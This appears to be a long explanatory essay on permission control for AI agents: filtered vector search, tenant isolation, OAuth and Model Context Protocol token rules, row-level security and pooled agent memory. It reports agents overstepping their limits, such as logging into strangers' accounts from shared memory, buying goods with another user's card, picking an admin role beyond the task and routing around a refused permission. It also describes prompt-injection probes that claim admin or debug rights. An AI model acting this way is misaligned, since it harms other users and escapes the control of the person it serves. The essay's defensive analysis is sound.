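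Those indexes can have poor recall. A graph index searches by moving between similar vectors, and if the filter excludes most of the vectors along the way, the search may run out of permitted ones to move to. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) found that stricter filters lowered recall in both graph and partition indexes, although one product, Milvus, maintained recall better. *JAG* (2026) compared methods on ten million vectors and required each to answer more than 5,000 queries a second. The recall of general-purpose methods fell gradually to zero as the share of items passing the filter shrank. Recall is worst when the permitted items are also far from the question, as with Alice and the salaries. *RACORN* (2026) tested this with 1% of items permitted, four fifths of them chosen from the far end of the ranking, and two filtered indexes never got above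 0.05 recall. Filtering first was unaffected, because it scores the same number of permitted items wherever they are in the ranking.

To check whether the index misses documents that users may read, a firm can run a sample of real questions through both the index and an exact search, and compare the results separately for people with narrow permissions. To show why missing documents matter, Han and colleagues give the example of a hospital, where a search that misses a record the doctor was allowed to see could change the treatment.

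### What happened when Arceo and Narsing tested the check

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, built three synthetic tenants called finance, engineering and legal. Each had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, with some overlap in subject. They tested four configurations, with and without the permission check and with the agent's loop running on either the user's machine or the server. In each configuration, they sent 300 ordinary questions and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned even one chunk from a tenant the user didn't belong to.

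Without the check, 98–100% of the probes leaked. With it, none did.

A finance user who asks an engineering question of a shared store will get engineering documents, since those are the best matches, so the probes were bound to leak unless something stopped them. The first figure therefore doesn't estimate how often real systems leak, but it does show that nothing else in the system prevented the leaks. In a separate test with artificial vectors, where different tenants' documents were very similar to one another, 52% of queries leaked without a check. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) found much the same with an agent's stored memories. Unscoped search put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 contexts, while scoped search put them into none, with no loss of recall.

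The check added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Contacting the login server took roughly 14 of these, finding the tenant's store took 5 and evaluating the policy took under 1. The model took 3 to 7 seconds to answer through a commercial service, so no user would notice the delay. In the artificial test, the check also raised the share of useful chunks in the top five from 0.200 to 0.433, because other tenants' documents no longer crowded out the relevant ones.

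Arceo and Narsing also sent 90 prompts per configuration that tried to get the system to ignore its rules, for instance by claiming to be an administrator or asking for a debug mode. Without the check, 72 of the 90 prompts caused a leak when the loop ran on the user's machine, and 56 did when it ran on the server. With the check, none did. They conclude that the defence resists prompt injection whatever the model does. That is right for these prompts, because the search software looks up the user's account and ignores any claim to be an administrator.

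But the user typed all 90 prompts, so the test covers a dishonest user trying to reach other people's documents. It leaves out indirect prompt injection, where every fetch passes the check because Alice may read the documents.

### What zero leaks in 300 probes can rule out

A system with a small leak rate can pass a test by luck. If each probe independently has a probability *p* of leaking, the chance of seeing no leaks in 300 probes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With *p* at 1%, that chance is about 5%. It is exactly 5% when *p* is about 0.99%, so a clean result excludes leak rates above that at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of probes, or about 3.3% for the 90 injection prompts.

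If 2,000 questions a day at a firm have an off-limits document among their best matches, a 1% leak rate would mean 20 leaks a day. A test of 300 probes can easily miss rarer faults. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated a system that applies its filter in application code, with the sort of bugs programmers make, and 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked. That rate mostly reflects the bugs they chose to simulate, but 300 probes would have a 55% chance of finding no leaks in such a system. When they moved the filter into the database, none of the 1,000 queries leaked, which is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%.

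The calculation assumes that the probes are independent, which is doubtful because they are synthetic questions about three subject areas and all run through the same code. In one way, this makes the limit too cautious, since the true rate for a given kind of request is likely to be far below 1%. A permission check is ordinary code, so if it correctly refuses one finance user's request for an engineering document, it will very probably refuse the next 299.

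In another way the limit isn't cautious enough, because it applies only to the kind of request in the test. Arceo and Narsing state four assumptions under which they say the leak rate must be zero. The login service has to match each user to the right tenant, and every document needs a correct ownership label that never changes. The system has to treat the model as untrusted and so isolate data before building the context. When the document store does the filtering itself, it has to apply the filters faithfully. The experiment checked that their code works as intended when those conditions hold. It didn't include an employee who had just changed departments or a chunk without a label, and 3,000 more probes of the same kind wouldn't test either case.

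Weak testing is common in this field. *Protection Is Not One Event* found that 72 of the 118 studies it covered reported single figures with no confidence intervals, repeated runs or statistical tests. Nearly all the teams had tested their own defences, and 108 of the studies reported an improvement. A better test would deliberately violate a defence's assumptions and measure how much protection is lost.

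### How scoping breaks in practice

A shared drive attaches the ACL to a document, but a search index holds chunks, so the program that splits the document has to copy the ACL onto every chunk. It may fail to do so for an attachment, a table it extracts separately, or a summary that another program wrote from the file. *Protection Is Not One Event* tested the effect of missing ACL labels on 192 documents under two access policies. With complete labels, a filter before the search blocked the unauthorised documents. When 12.5% of the labels were removed and the software treated unlabelled chunks as open to all, verbatim copying returned at a rate of 9.4% to 12.5%, so at worst the leak rate equalled the share of missing labels.

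A search that returns chunks without a permission label is said to "fail open". One that hides them "fails closed", which is the safer default. But then a faulty import makes documents disappear from search, and engineers are more likely to hear from people who are missing documents than from people whose documents are exposed. An import program that refused to store unlabeled chunks would reveal the fault immediately, before any documents disappeared from search or were exposed.

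Labels that were correct when the software wrote them can also become wrong later. If Bob moves from finance to sales, the shared drive removes his access immediately, but the search index keeps using its own copy of the permissions until the next update. OpenFGA warns that firms must keep the copies in sync when documents come from Google Drive or SharePoint. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the update can be a big job, because a policy change affects every chunk the policy covers. Budigi and Sirigiri measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between two copies of the data in their test, which hardly matters, but a nightly update leaves a gap of up to a day.

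Outdated permissions are a bigger problem with agents because agents work fast. According to *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), the number of improper requests after a user loses access grows with the request rate multiplied by the refresh interval. Suppose the index updates hourly and Bob loses access just after an update. Before the next update, he might open ten finance files by hand, while an agent making 30 requests a minute could make 1,800 requests. The paper proposes limiting how many times an agent may use a permission before checking it again. With a limit of 50, the agent can make at most 50 improper requests, however fast it runs.

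A firm can also run two checks. The software first filters on the copied labels, which gives complete results, and then looks up the few remaining chunks in the live permission record before passing them to the model. Ten lookups take little time, and Bob loses access as soon as the drive records his removal. Filtering after the search is useful as this second check, though it is a poor main defence. Someone who has just gained access must still wait for the labels to update, which is inconvenient but exposes no data.

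Deleted documents can also leak. Many vector stores mark a chunk as deleted but leave its vector in the index, and *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that software can rebuild text from those vectors. Ordinary searches no longer return the chunk, so the risk is that someone obtains the index file. Removing the vectors is difficult. Han and colleagues explain that taking a role's vectors out of a shared graph can cut the links that the search follows and force the firm to rebuild the whole index.

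Callers can leave out some filters. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, the check stopped every leak even when the agent's loop ran on the user's machine, but only because the program on that machine called the protected search. A modified program could call the unprotected one, and the leak rate would go back to 100%. Running the loop on the server prevents this. In their tests, it added about three seconds to each answer and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle at busy times. Those are real drawbacks, but it is still worth doing wherever users shouldn't all see the same things.

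In an agent, the model often calls the search tool. If the model also fills in which department's documents to search, a mistake or a cleverly worded request can change whose files the search covers. It is safer for the model to write only the question, while the server takes the user's identity from the login and adds the access filter itself, as Arceo and Narsing's system does.

Using a second model as the filter doesn't solve this either. *ARBITER* (2025) tested such a filter as a supplement to ordinary role permissions and reports 85% accuracy on synthetic roles. It describes the filter as not ready for deployment.

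The check also has to cover every fetch, and an agent may make many for one question. Some systems search for a few starting chunks and then follow links, such as from a project to its members and from the members to their other files. A system that checks only the first search would let Alice start from a project page that everyone can read and reach Bob's performance review two links later. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that checks permission again at every link.

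## Whose permissions should an agent use when it calls a tool?

An agent should normally use the permissions of the person it is working for, limited to those the task needs. A search index can apply that rule to documents, but agents also query databases, open mailboxes and call other companies' services, and each of those systems must be able to identify the person behind the call. Many firms avoid this work by giving the agent one login with broad rights, a shortcut that was causing problems decades before language models were connected to databases.

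### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented computer time to customers in the 1970s. The customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Anyone using it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, so that it could record statistics there on how people used the programming language. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

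One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which allowed the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in that directory, because some people had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code had been correct until Tymshare granted the licence.

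Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, with no way to indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare added a command that let a program "switch hats" between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no such capability for that file.

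### One request, two kinds of access

An agent with a service account is in the same position as the compiler. Ordinary business software often uses service accounts too, but a programmer writes its queries in advance, with a fixed place for the customer number from the login. In an agent, the model may write the query itself, with only the prompt to identify whom it is serving.

Suppose Alice types, "Show my last invoice."

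| Step | Service account | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|
| Alice signs in | The software adds "The user is Alice, number 1041" to the context | The software obtains a token for Alice that permits reading invoices, works only at the invoice service and expires in five minutes |
| The model calls the tool | It writes a query for the newest invoice belonging to user 1041 | It asks for the newest invoice, and the software attaches the token, which the model never sees |
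| The data source checks | May this account read the invoice table? Yes | Which invoices may Alice read? |
| Result | Alice's invoice | Alice's invoice |

The service account and delegated access both give the right answer to an honest request, so a firm that tests only honest requests will see no difference. Suppose Alice instead types, "Show Bob's last invoice." With the service account, only the model can refuse. If Alice convinces the model that she is covering for Bob, or the model enters the wrong user number, the database returns Bob's invoice because the service account may read it. With delegated access, the model may also refuse, but if it requests Bob's invoice, the invoice service checks Alice's permissions and rejects the request.

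An agent's access depends on three conditions. It should be able to read an item *d* only if

*user*(Alice, *d*) **and** *grant*(agent, *d*) **and** *task*(request, *d*)

The *user* condition holds if Alice is allowed to read the item herself. The *grant* condition holds if she has let this agent use that permission, and the *task* condition holds if her request calls for reading it. Delegated access enforces the *user* and *grant* conditions with ordinary code, but nothing comparable exists for the *task* condition.

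Some tasks require more access than the user has. Alice may be entitled to know the average salary at her grade but not the individual salaries, so an agent limited to her permissions can't work out the average. The safe solution, similar to Hardy's, is a small tool with its own access to the salary table that can return only an average, and only for groups large enough to hide any one person's salary. The model can call this tool but never gets its wider permissions. An agent that serves no particular user, such as one that indexes the public website overnight, can reasonably have its own account.

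### How the token gets there

The usual standard for delegated access is OAuth, which lets Alice give an application limited access to her account without giving it her password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence for an agent that connects to a protected server:

1. The agent's software calls the invoice server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply states where to sign in and which scope, or kind of access, the call requires, for example "invoices:read".
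2. The software opens a browser page at the sign-in service. Alice logs in and approves the request.
3. The sign-in service sends a one-time code back through the browser.
4. The software exchanges the code for an access token. It must also send a secret that it created before Alice signed in, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
5. The software repeats its call with the token attached. The server checks the token and replies.

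Many tokens are signed records that contain the user's identity, the service they are for, the permitted scopes and an expiry time. The signature lets the server detect any alteration, which it can't do with text in a prompt.

Anyone who steals an access token can make requests that look legitimate, so the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short lifetimes. But a job that runs all night needs a refresh token, which lets the software obtain new access tokens while Alice is asleep. The agent therefore keeps its access until somebody revokes it, although the short lifetime still limits what a thief can do with a stolen access token.

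Permissions are harder to handle when one service has to call another. Suppose the invoice server keeps its PDFs in a separate document store. If it fetches them with its own service account, the confused deputy problem returns. Token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693, avoids this. The invoice server sends Alice's token to the sign-in service and requests a new one for the document store. The new token can carry narrower rights and identify Alice as the user and the invoice server as the party acting for her. The document store can then log both, which removes the difficulty Reid and colleagues raised about tracing actions through shared accounts. However, each extra service requires another exchange, and the sign-in service has to support it.

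### Making the database do the check

If the agent queries a database directly, row-level security can apply Alice's rights there. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, and the database adds the rule to every query. In PostgreSQL, it might look like this:

```
CREATE POLICY own_invoices ON invoices
USING (owner_id = current_setting('app.user_id'));
```

Before each request, the software sets `app.user_id` to Alice's identifier, taken from her login. The model can then write a query for every invoice in the table and get only Alice's. A query for Bob's invoice returns no rows and no error, which protects Bob but may lead the agent to tell Alice, falsely, that he has no invoices.

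The rule works only if each query runs under the right identity. PostgreSQL skips row-level security for administrators and, by default, for the table's owner, so an agent that connects under the owner's account can read every user's rows. In a connection pool, if the software sets Alice's identifier for a whole connection instead of a single transaction, Bob's request may reuse that connection and run as Alice, much as ChatGPT's users received each other's records in 2023.

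Agents that write their own database commands have a less obvious weakness. In PostgreSQL, any user can change a custom setting like `app.user_id`, so a model that can run any command could change it to Bob's identifier and then query Bob's data. To prevent this, the software should either refuse commands that change the setting or connect to the database with a separate account for each person.

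### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the current version of the protocol on 28 July 2026. An agent's software must state which server it wants a token for, both when it sends Alice to sign in and when it collects the token. A server must reject any token that was not issued for it, and it must never forward a token it receives to another service. To call another service, it must use a separate token from that service's own sign-in system.

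The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against forwarding tokens from one service to another. If services accept each other's tokens, an attacker who breaks into one can use its tokens at the others. Forwarding a token can also cause the second service to log the wrong caller.

The same document describes a confused deputy in the sign-in process. Suppose a proxy connects many AI applications to a file-storage company, which identifies them all by the proxy's single ID. Alice approves the proxy once, and the storage company leaves a cookie in her browser to record her approval. An attacker registers an application with the proxy and sends Alice a link. When she clicks it, the storage company finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the proxy sends the resulting code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses it to open Alice's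 files. To prevent this, the proxy must get her consent separately for each application.

These rules have gaps. Authorisation is optional in the protocol. Servers that run on the user's own machine typically read credentials from its settings instead of following the sign-in sequence, and those credentials can be as broad as whoever put them there allowed. The token rules also don't settle whose rights a server uses for its onward calls. A server could require a valid token from Alice and then query the invoice system with a service account. This would satisfy the token rules, because the service account's token is also a separate one issued by the right sign-in system. The specification's instruction that servers "take all necessary steps" to keep data from unauthorised parties should rule this out, but it leaves the steps to the developer.

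An agent's set of scopes also tends to grow. When a call needs a scope that the agent lacks, under the protocol the software requests a new token with the missing scope plus the scopes it requested earlier. Alice doesn't have to approve the same access twice, but an agent that needed her calendar at nine and her invoices at ten can still read both at noon, when it is working on something else.

### When the permissions themselves are too generous

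Microsoft 365 Copilot already works with each employee's own permissions, but it has still caused problems by showing staff files that they had always been able to open but didn't know about. Suppose someone in HR put a salary review in a SharePoint folder in 2019 and shared it with "Everyone except external users", a group that covers the whole staff. For years nobody outside HR opened it, because they didn't know it was there. Then the firm buys Copilot, and an engineer who asks what colleagues earn gets an answer with a link to the review. The *user* condition in the formula above holds, and the check works correctly.

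Microsoft says Copilot shows people only what they could already see, so the remedy is to correct the permissions. It gives administrators reports on widely shared sites and lets them require the sites' owners to review who has access. For firms that can't finish this quickly, it introduced Restricted SharePoint Search in 2024, which limited company-wide search and Copilot to a list of up to 100 approved sites, along with files the user already worked with. Another setting hides a chosen site from Copilot and company-wide search without changing its permissions. Firms can also attach sensitivity labels to documents and encrypt them so that people can open a file but Copilot can't extract its text.

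Critics reply that this makes customers repair, at short notice, a weakness that the new product turned into a problem. Those files had been protected in practice because they were hard to find, even if no security engineer would have relied on that. The work also falls on site owners, who may not remember why they shared a folder. Labels protect only the documents that have them.

The HR folder's permissions were wrong before Copilot, since a curious employee with the right search words could have found the folder. But discovery becomes much more likely when a tool searches every folder by meaning each time anyone asks a question. That is a good reason to review the most sensitive sites before switching an assistant on, and I think hiding a site while its owner checks it is a fair use of Microsoft's temporary settings. Leaving those settings on indefinitely hides the bad permissions from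 Copilot without correcting them.

### A right to read is not a reason to read

Even correct permissions can give an agent more access than its task requires. Alice is allowed to read her own medical letters, but an assistant has no reason to open them when she asks it to book a train. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, found that agents can stay within their permissions and still go beyond the task.

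An agent can make this worse by choosing broader permissions than its task needs. In an example from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), someone asked the company's coding agent to set up read-only access to billing, but the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control before an automated check stopped it.

Scopes help a little, because a token for "invoices:read" can't open mail. But "mail:read" covers all of Alice's mail, and replying to Bob about Thursday's meeting requires only one thread. Delegation also doesn't stop an instruction Bob has hidden in his message, because the agent follows it with Alice's rights.

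A stricter system would work out what access each task needs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for letting users control agents' permissions, including MiniScope, which calculates the smallest set of privileges a task requires. The paper looks for three qualities: little effort for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement by a deterministic control, meaning a check in ordinary code that gives the same result whatever the model outputs. None of the 21 proposals fully achieved all three.

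The difficulty is deciding which permissions the task needs. The user could decide when asked, or software could predict the user's decision.

### Can software predict what a person would allow?

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues tested whether people's permission decisions could be predicted. They asked 205 people in the United States to "train" an imaginary personal assistant by each answering 20 questions about sharing particular data with particular tools, such as a Social Security number with a tax service. Participants could choose to always share, share this time, refuse this time, or never share. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

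The researchers then built a predictor from two parts. One was a language model given a person's earlier decisions and some facts about them, such as age and trust in AI. The other used the method behind film recommendations, which predicts a person's choices from those of people who chose similarly in the past.

The combined predictor matched people's decisions 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and Alice, in line with the study's proportions, would allow 69 and refuse 31. The predictor would wrongly share about five items and wrongly withhold about ten. When it decided only where it was confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided just 25.9% of requests. Alice would have to answer the other 74 herself, and one or two of the 26 automatic decisions would be wrong.

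For a new user with no history, accuracy was 66.9%. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 69% on the same data, so accuracy alone means little here. The predictor shared 31% of what people wanted to withhold, while the always-yes program would have shared all of it. After one to four questions from the user's history, accuracy reached 77.7%.

The predictor's accuracy varied widely between users, averaging 69.7% for the worst-served fifth and 97.6% for the best-served fifth. It also tended to be too strict with sensitive data. When people had agreed to share their payment details, it refused 87.5% of the time.

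The test was easier than real use would be. Wu and colleagues scored the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up fewer than half of the total. In the other answers, people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, presumably because their decision depended on the circumstances. Those cases are likely to be the hardest to predict. The test also apparently left out the requests for unnecessary data, so it can't show whether the predictor would catch an agent that asks for too much. The answers came from a questionnaire, where agreeing to share a passport number carried no risk.

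Another problem with copying people's choices is that people share more than they need to, so an agent that predicted those choices perfectly would also overshare. When participants wrongly believed that a task required some item, they shared it about 78% of the time. Even when they correctly saw that it was unnecessary, they shared it 38% of the time.

### Compared with asking each time

Alternatively, the agent can ask the user before each action. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents mostly either do this or leave the decision to an AI reviewer that users can barely inspect or control. In early summer 2026, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action under a permission policy, and users could not give it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission policies that users could set.

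Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how well people use approval prompts. The study had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 40% of the excessive actions, and 12 of the 34 let the assistant read recent bank transactions that nobody had asked it to look at. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many would consider helpful. Excluding that call, the approval rate was 32%, which is still high for people who had only 18 prompts to read.

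In a second group, an AI reviewer handled routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven excessive actions, and users approved them 46% of the time. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67% of the time. Yan recruited some of this third group later and without random assignment, so the differences between groups are less certain than the finding that all three approved many excessive actions.

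People pay less attention to permission prompts as a session goes on. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of them. It also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt containing a clearly dangerous command midway through their work. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused it only about 5% of the time. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the company was making the case for its reviewer, and the testers had less to lose than usual because they were not working on their own projects. An unnecessary request to read someone's mail would probably be harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command.

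The prompt may also lack the information needed to judge an action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, "Open the March folder?" looks harmless unless Alice knows what is in the folder and where the agent will send the contents.

Wu's 15% of wrong grants and Yan's 40% don't show that the predictor outperforms people, because the two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues checked whether software agreed with a person's stated wishes, while Yan checked whether a person refused what the task didn't require. If someone willingly approves the bank transactions, Yan would count that as a failure, but Wu and colleagues would count a predictor that approves them for that person as a success.

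The data source, not prediction or prompts, should decide whether Alice can see Bob's invoice, because a 15% error rate would be unacceptable for that decision. Prediction and prompts are useful afterwards, for choosing among the things Alice is allowed to see. A sensible design would automate the confident cases and rarely ask the user. People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

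A refusal also has to cover more than one tool. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies them access. If Alice refuses to let her assistant read her bank transactions, it may search her mail for bank statements instead, and its token for her mail will allow that.

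## What can go wrong when an agent's memory serves several users?

When an agent keeps everyone's notes in one store, known as pooled memory, it can show one person what another told it in confidence. It can also act in the wrong person's account, or apply one person's habits to everybody's work. Mail and shared files already have permissions, but the agent writes its own notes, so a note has an owner only if the software records one.

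Firms have good reason to pool an assistant's memory across employees. If the assistant learns while helping one employee that the travel portal rejects bookings without a cost code, it can spare the others the same trouble. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) measured the benefit by giving agents several kinds of memory and removing one kind at a time. Memory improved the agents' results by 15.3 points with every kind, but by only 9.0 points without the shared notes.

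### How a note loses its owner

Suppose Bob tells the assistant, "I'm at the hospital on Friday morning, so please move my one-to-one."

1. After the conversation, the software asks a language model to pick out facts worth keeping. It knows from the login that Bob is speaking, so it could save his identity with each fact. If it saves only the model's text, the note might read "Hospital on Friday morning, move one-to-one."
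2. Notes pile up, so a program regularly merges similar ones, a step called consolidation. It might combine Bob's note with one of Alice's into "Two people are away on Friday, one at the hospital." Now the note has two sources, and the software needs a rule for who may read it.
3. Alice asks who could cover for her on Friday, and the software finds the closest notes, as it would find documents.
4. The software turns those notes into text for the context. Even if the database has an owner column, this step may leave it out, and then the model can't tell whose appointment it is.

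Agents are likely to lose information when they consolidate memories. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes each round of consolidation as a rewrite that drops useful details. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports a case in which the program rebuilt each merged note's background data from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including a count of how much evidence supported each lesson and a tag that another team relied on. The owner's name was not lost in this case, but it would be if the list omitted the owner field. The developers now run a test that fails if the evidence count changes during a merge, and a firm could test owners the same way. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) offers a benchmark for a related problem, in which consolidation erases the record of who made a claim and what authority they had.

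### Another person's login in the notes

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) traces saved passwords from the memory store to the damage they could do. The study used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, where 99 fictional users have working accounts. The shared memory store held 763 past logins from all the users.

The researchers first measured what they call exposure, which happens when another user's login for an app the task requires enters the context. For each of 414 tasks, the software retrieved the five best-matching notes. These included another user's login for 84.7% of the required apps, and for at least one required app in 99.5% of the tasks. Similarity search should produce this result, since one person's Gmail note looks much like another's. Exposure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 combinations of note wording, query,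 search method and number of notes, and only a separate store for each user eliminated it.

The agents seldom used these logins. DeepSeek Flash entered another person's account in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes were worded as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 0 of 30 runs with notes worded as facts about the current user. Finding no cases in 60 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%.

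When an agent's memory brings one user's login into another user's session, that exposure is a security fault even if the agent ignores the login. Once the password is in the context, a user might persuade the model to repeat it, and a logging system may keep a copy. But a firm learns little about how often an agent will act on exposed logins by counting exposures.

To find out what makes an agent act, So and colleagues built a stress test. In otherwise accurate notes, they replaced the user's login for one app with another user's valid login. The heading described the notes as credentials from "my previous sessions" that the agent could use to log in directly. The only warning was that the username didn't match the user's name and contact details, which appeared above the notes. Seven models each attempted 35 tasks.

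Without any memory, none of the seven models entered another person's account. When the memory record named no owner, each model entered another person's account in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs, and the account was changed in 4 to 15 of those runs. The agents rarely checked whose account they were in. In a related set of runs, DeepSeek looked up the account's profile after 12 of 98 such logins, and Sonnet 5 did so after 5 of 116.

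In 29 runs by three of the models, the agent used someone else's account and still passed AppWorld's official check. A firm that measured only finished tasks would have counted these runs as successes.

### From exposure to harm

The paper separates three events and multiplies their rates:

harm = exposure × use given exposure × change given use

Exposure is the share of runs in which the context holds another user's login. The second term is the share of those runs in which the agent acts in that user's account, and the third is the share of *those* in which the account ends up different. In the stress test every run was exposed. DeepSeek used the ownerless login in 31 of 35 runs and changed the victim's account in 10 of the 31:

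1 × 31/35 × 10/31 = 10/35 ≈ 29%

Sonnet 5 also used the login in 31 runs but changed the account in 15, which gives 43%.

The formula is exact only if an agent needs a login from its context to enter a stranger's account, and if a person's data can change only through that person's own login. Both conditions held in AppWorld, where none of 500 runs without memory entered another account and none of 675 checked runs without a stranger's login changed a victim's data. The second condition would fail in an office where Alice can edit Bob's calendar from her own account, and the formula would then miss some of the harm.

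Using the 84.7% as the first term in the formula would combine two different experiments. The 84.7% describes apps in an ordinary pooled store, while 31/35 comes from notes designed to mislead. That calculation would give harm of about 24% for DeepSeek, but with the ordinary store, DeepSeek's rate of use was between 0 and 5%, depending on the wording.

The last term also undercounts privacy harm, because reading someone's data doesn't change it. On the Gmail tasks in the stress test, DeepSeek entered the wrong mailbox in 9 of 11 runs, and in 8 of those 9 it only read the mail. Reading the wrong person's mail is already a leak, so the middle term matters more than the last for cross-user leakage.

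### What naming the owner changes

An agent used a stranger's login mainly when its notes contained no other login. Putting the user's own login back beside the stranger's reduced misuse from 31 of 35 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and to none for Sonnet 5. When the notes contained three strangers' logins instead of one, misuse fell to 10 runs for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet 5. Retrieving fewer notes can therefore increase misuse. With ordinary search results reworded as the user's own records, DeepSeek entered the wrong account in 8 of 60 runs when it received five notes, and in 34 to 36 of 60 when it received only the best match.

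Naming the owner worked better still. So and colleagues compared two versions of a note that were identical except that one began "Earlier session:" and the other "Earlier session for" followed by the owner's name. In 305 paired runs, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 to 1. Four of the models accounted for 91 of the 92, and the other three hardly ever acted on either version. Naming the owner also worked when the usernames were phone numbers, cutting misuse from 17 of 35 runs to none for both DeepSeek and Sonnet 5, so the models weren't simply matching the name against an email address.

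The position of the owner's name also mattered. When a tag such as "[account owner: Katie Simpson]" came at the end of the line, Grok 4.7 stopped using the stranger's login entirely, but DeepSeek still used it in 23 of 35 runs and Sonnet 5 in 28. In one run, a user asked for earbuds, and DeepSeek ignored the tag, bought them with Katie Simpson's saved card and sent them to her address. When the owner's name was in a field at the start of the line, misuse fell to 4 runs for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet 5. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's own credentials helped less, reducing misuse from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet 5.

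Naming the owner in session notes made three models less effective. When the notes held only the user's own logins, each model completed three to five fewer of the 35 tasks than with no memory. Putting the owner in a field at the start of the line seemed to avoid part of the problem, since agents then trusted the stored passwords about as much as in plain records.

The evidence comes from one simulated environment, and templates produced most of the notes. When a language model wrote the notes instead, neither DeepSeek nor Sonnet 5 used a stranger's login in 60 runs, with or without owner names. The researchers chose the owner-name comparison as their main hypothesis after collecting most of the data, and they present it as exploratory. Still, the effect is large and recurred on a second set of tasks.

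### When a colleague's habit changes the answer

Pooled memory can also do damage without revealing anything. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks a hospital's agent to count last year's patients, and the agent correctly answers 0 for the previous calendar year. A colleague asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The agent stores that definition. When a third person asks the original question, the agent applies the colleague's definition and wrongly answers 2. The paper calls this unintentional cross-user contamination.

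The researchers measured contamination with GPT-4o in three settings: two databases of hospital records and a simulated Slack workspace. They wrote conventions that were harmless in their original context, such as rounding costs to whole numbers. They paired each convention with up to three later tasks on a related subject, keeping only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention. They then ran each pair three times with the convention in shared memory. Contamination rates were 59.6% and 70.7% for the two hospital databases and 57.4% for Slack.

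The 57–71% is the share of selected test runs in which one user's harmless convention changed another user's answer, not a rate of data leaks. In the example, the third person gets a wrong number of patients but learns nothing private about the second. The range also doesn't estimate how often this happens in a workplace, because the researchers chose conventions and tasks that were likely to conflict.

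The remedy depends on whether the problem is leakage or contamination. Leakage gives accurate information to someone who isn't entitled to it. In contamination, the agent gives a wrong answer to a user who may be entitled to read every note involved. Permission checks won't stop contamination among colleagues who share a project, because they are all allowed to read the note that caused the wrong answer.

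Yang and colleagues tried a filter that rewrites each interaction before the agent stores it, removing personal preferences and local definitions. This cut contamination from 57% to 6% on Slack, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital databases. The hospital agent also stores the code it writes, where a rounding rule can remain after the filter has removed it from the text.

### Faults in working memory systems

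Faults like those in the simulations have also been found in working software. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that members of their team had built. A customer can divide its agents into groups, and an agent with low privileges should be able to read only its own group's notes. On 30 May 2026, such an agent requested another group's note by its identifier and received it. The software had identified the agent, but the code that fetched the note checked only that the agent and the note belonged to the same customer. The developers fixed the fault the next day, and all 36 such requests in a retest failed.

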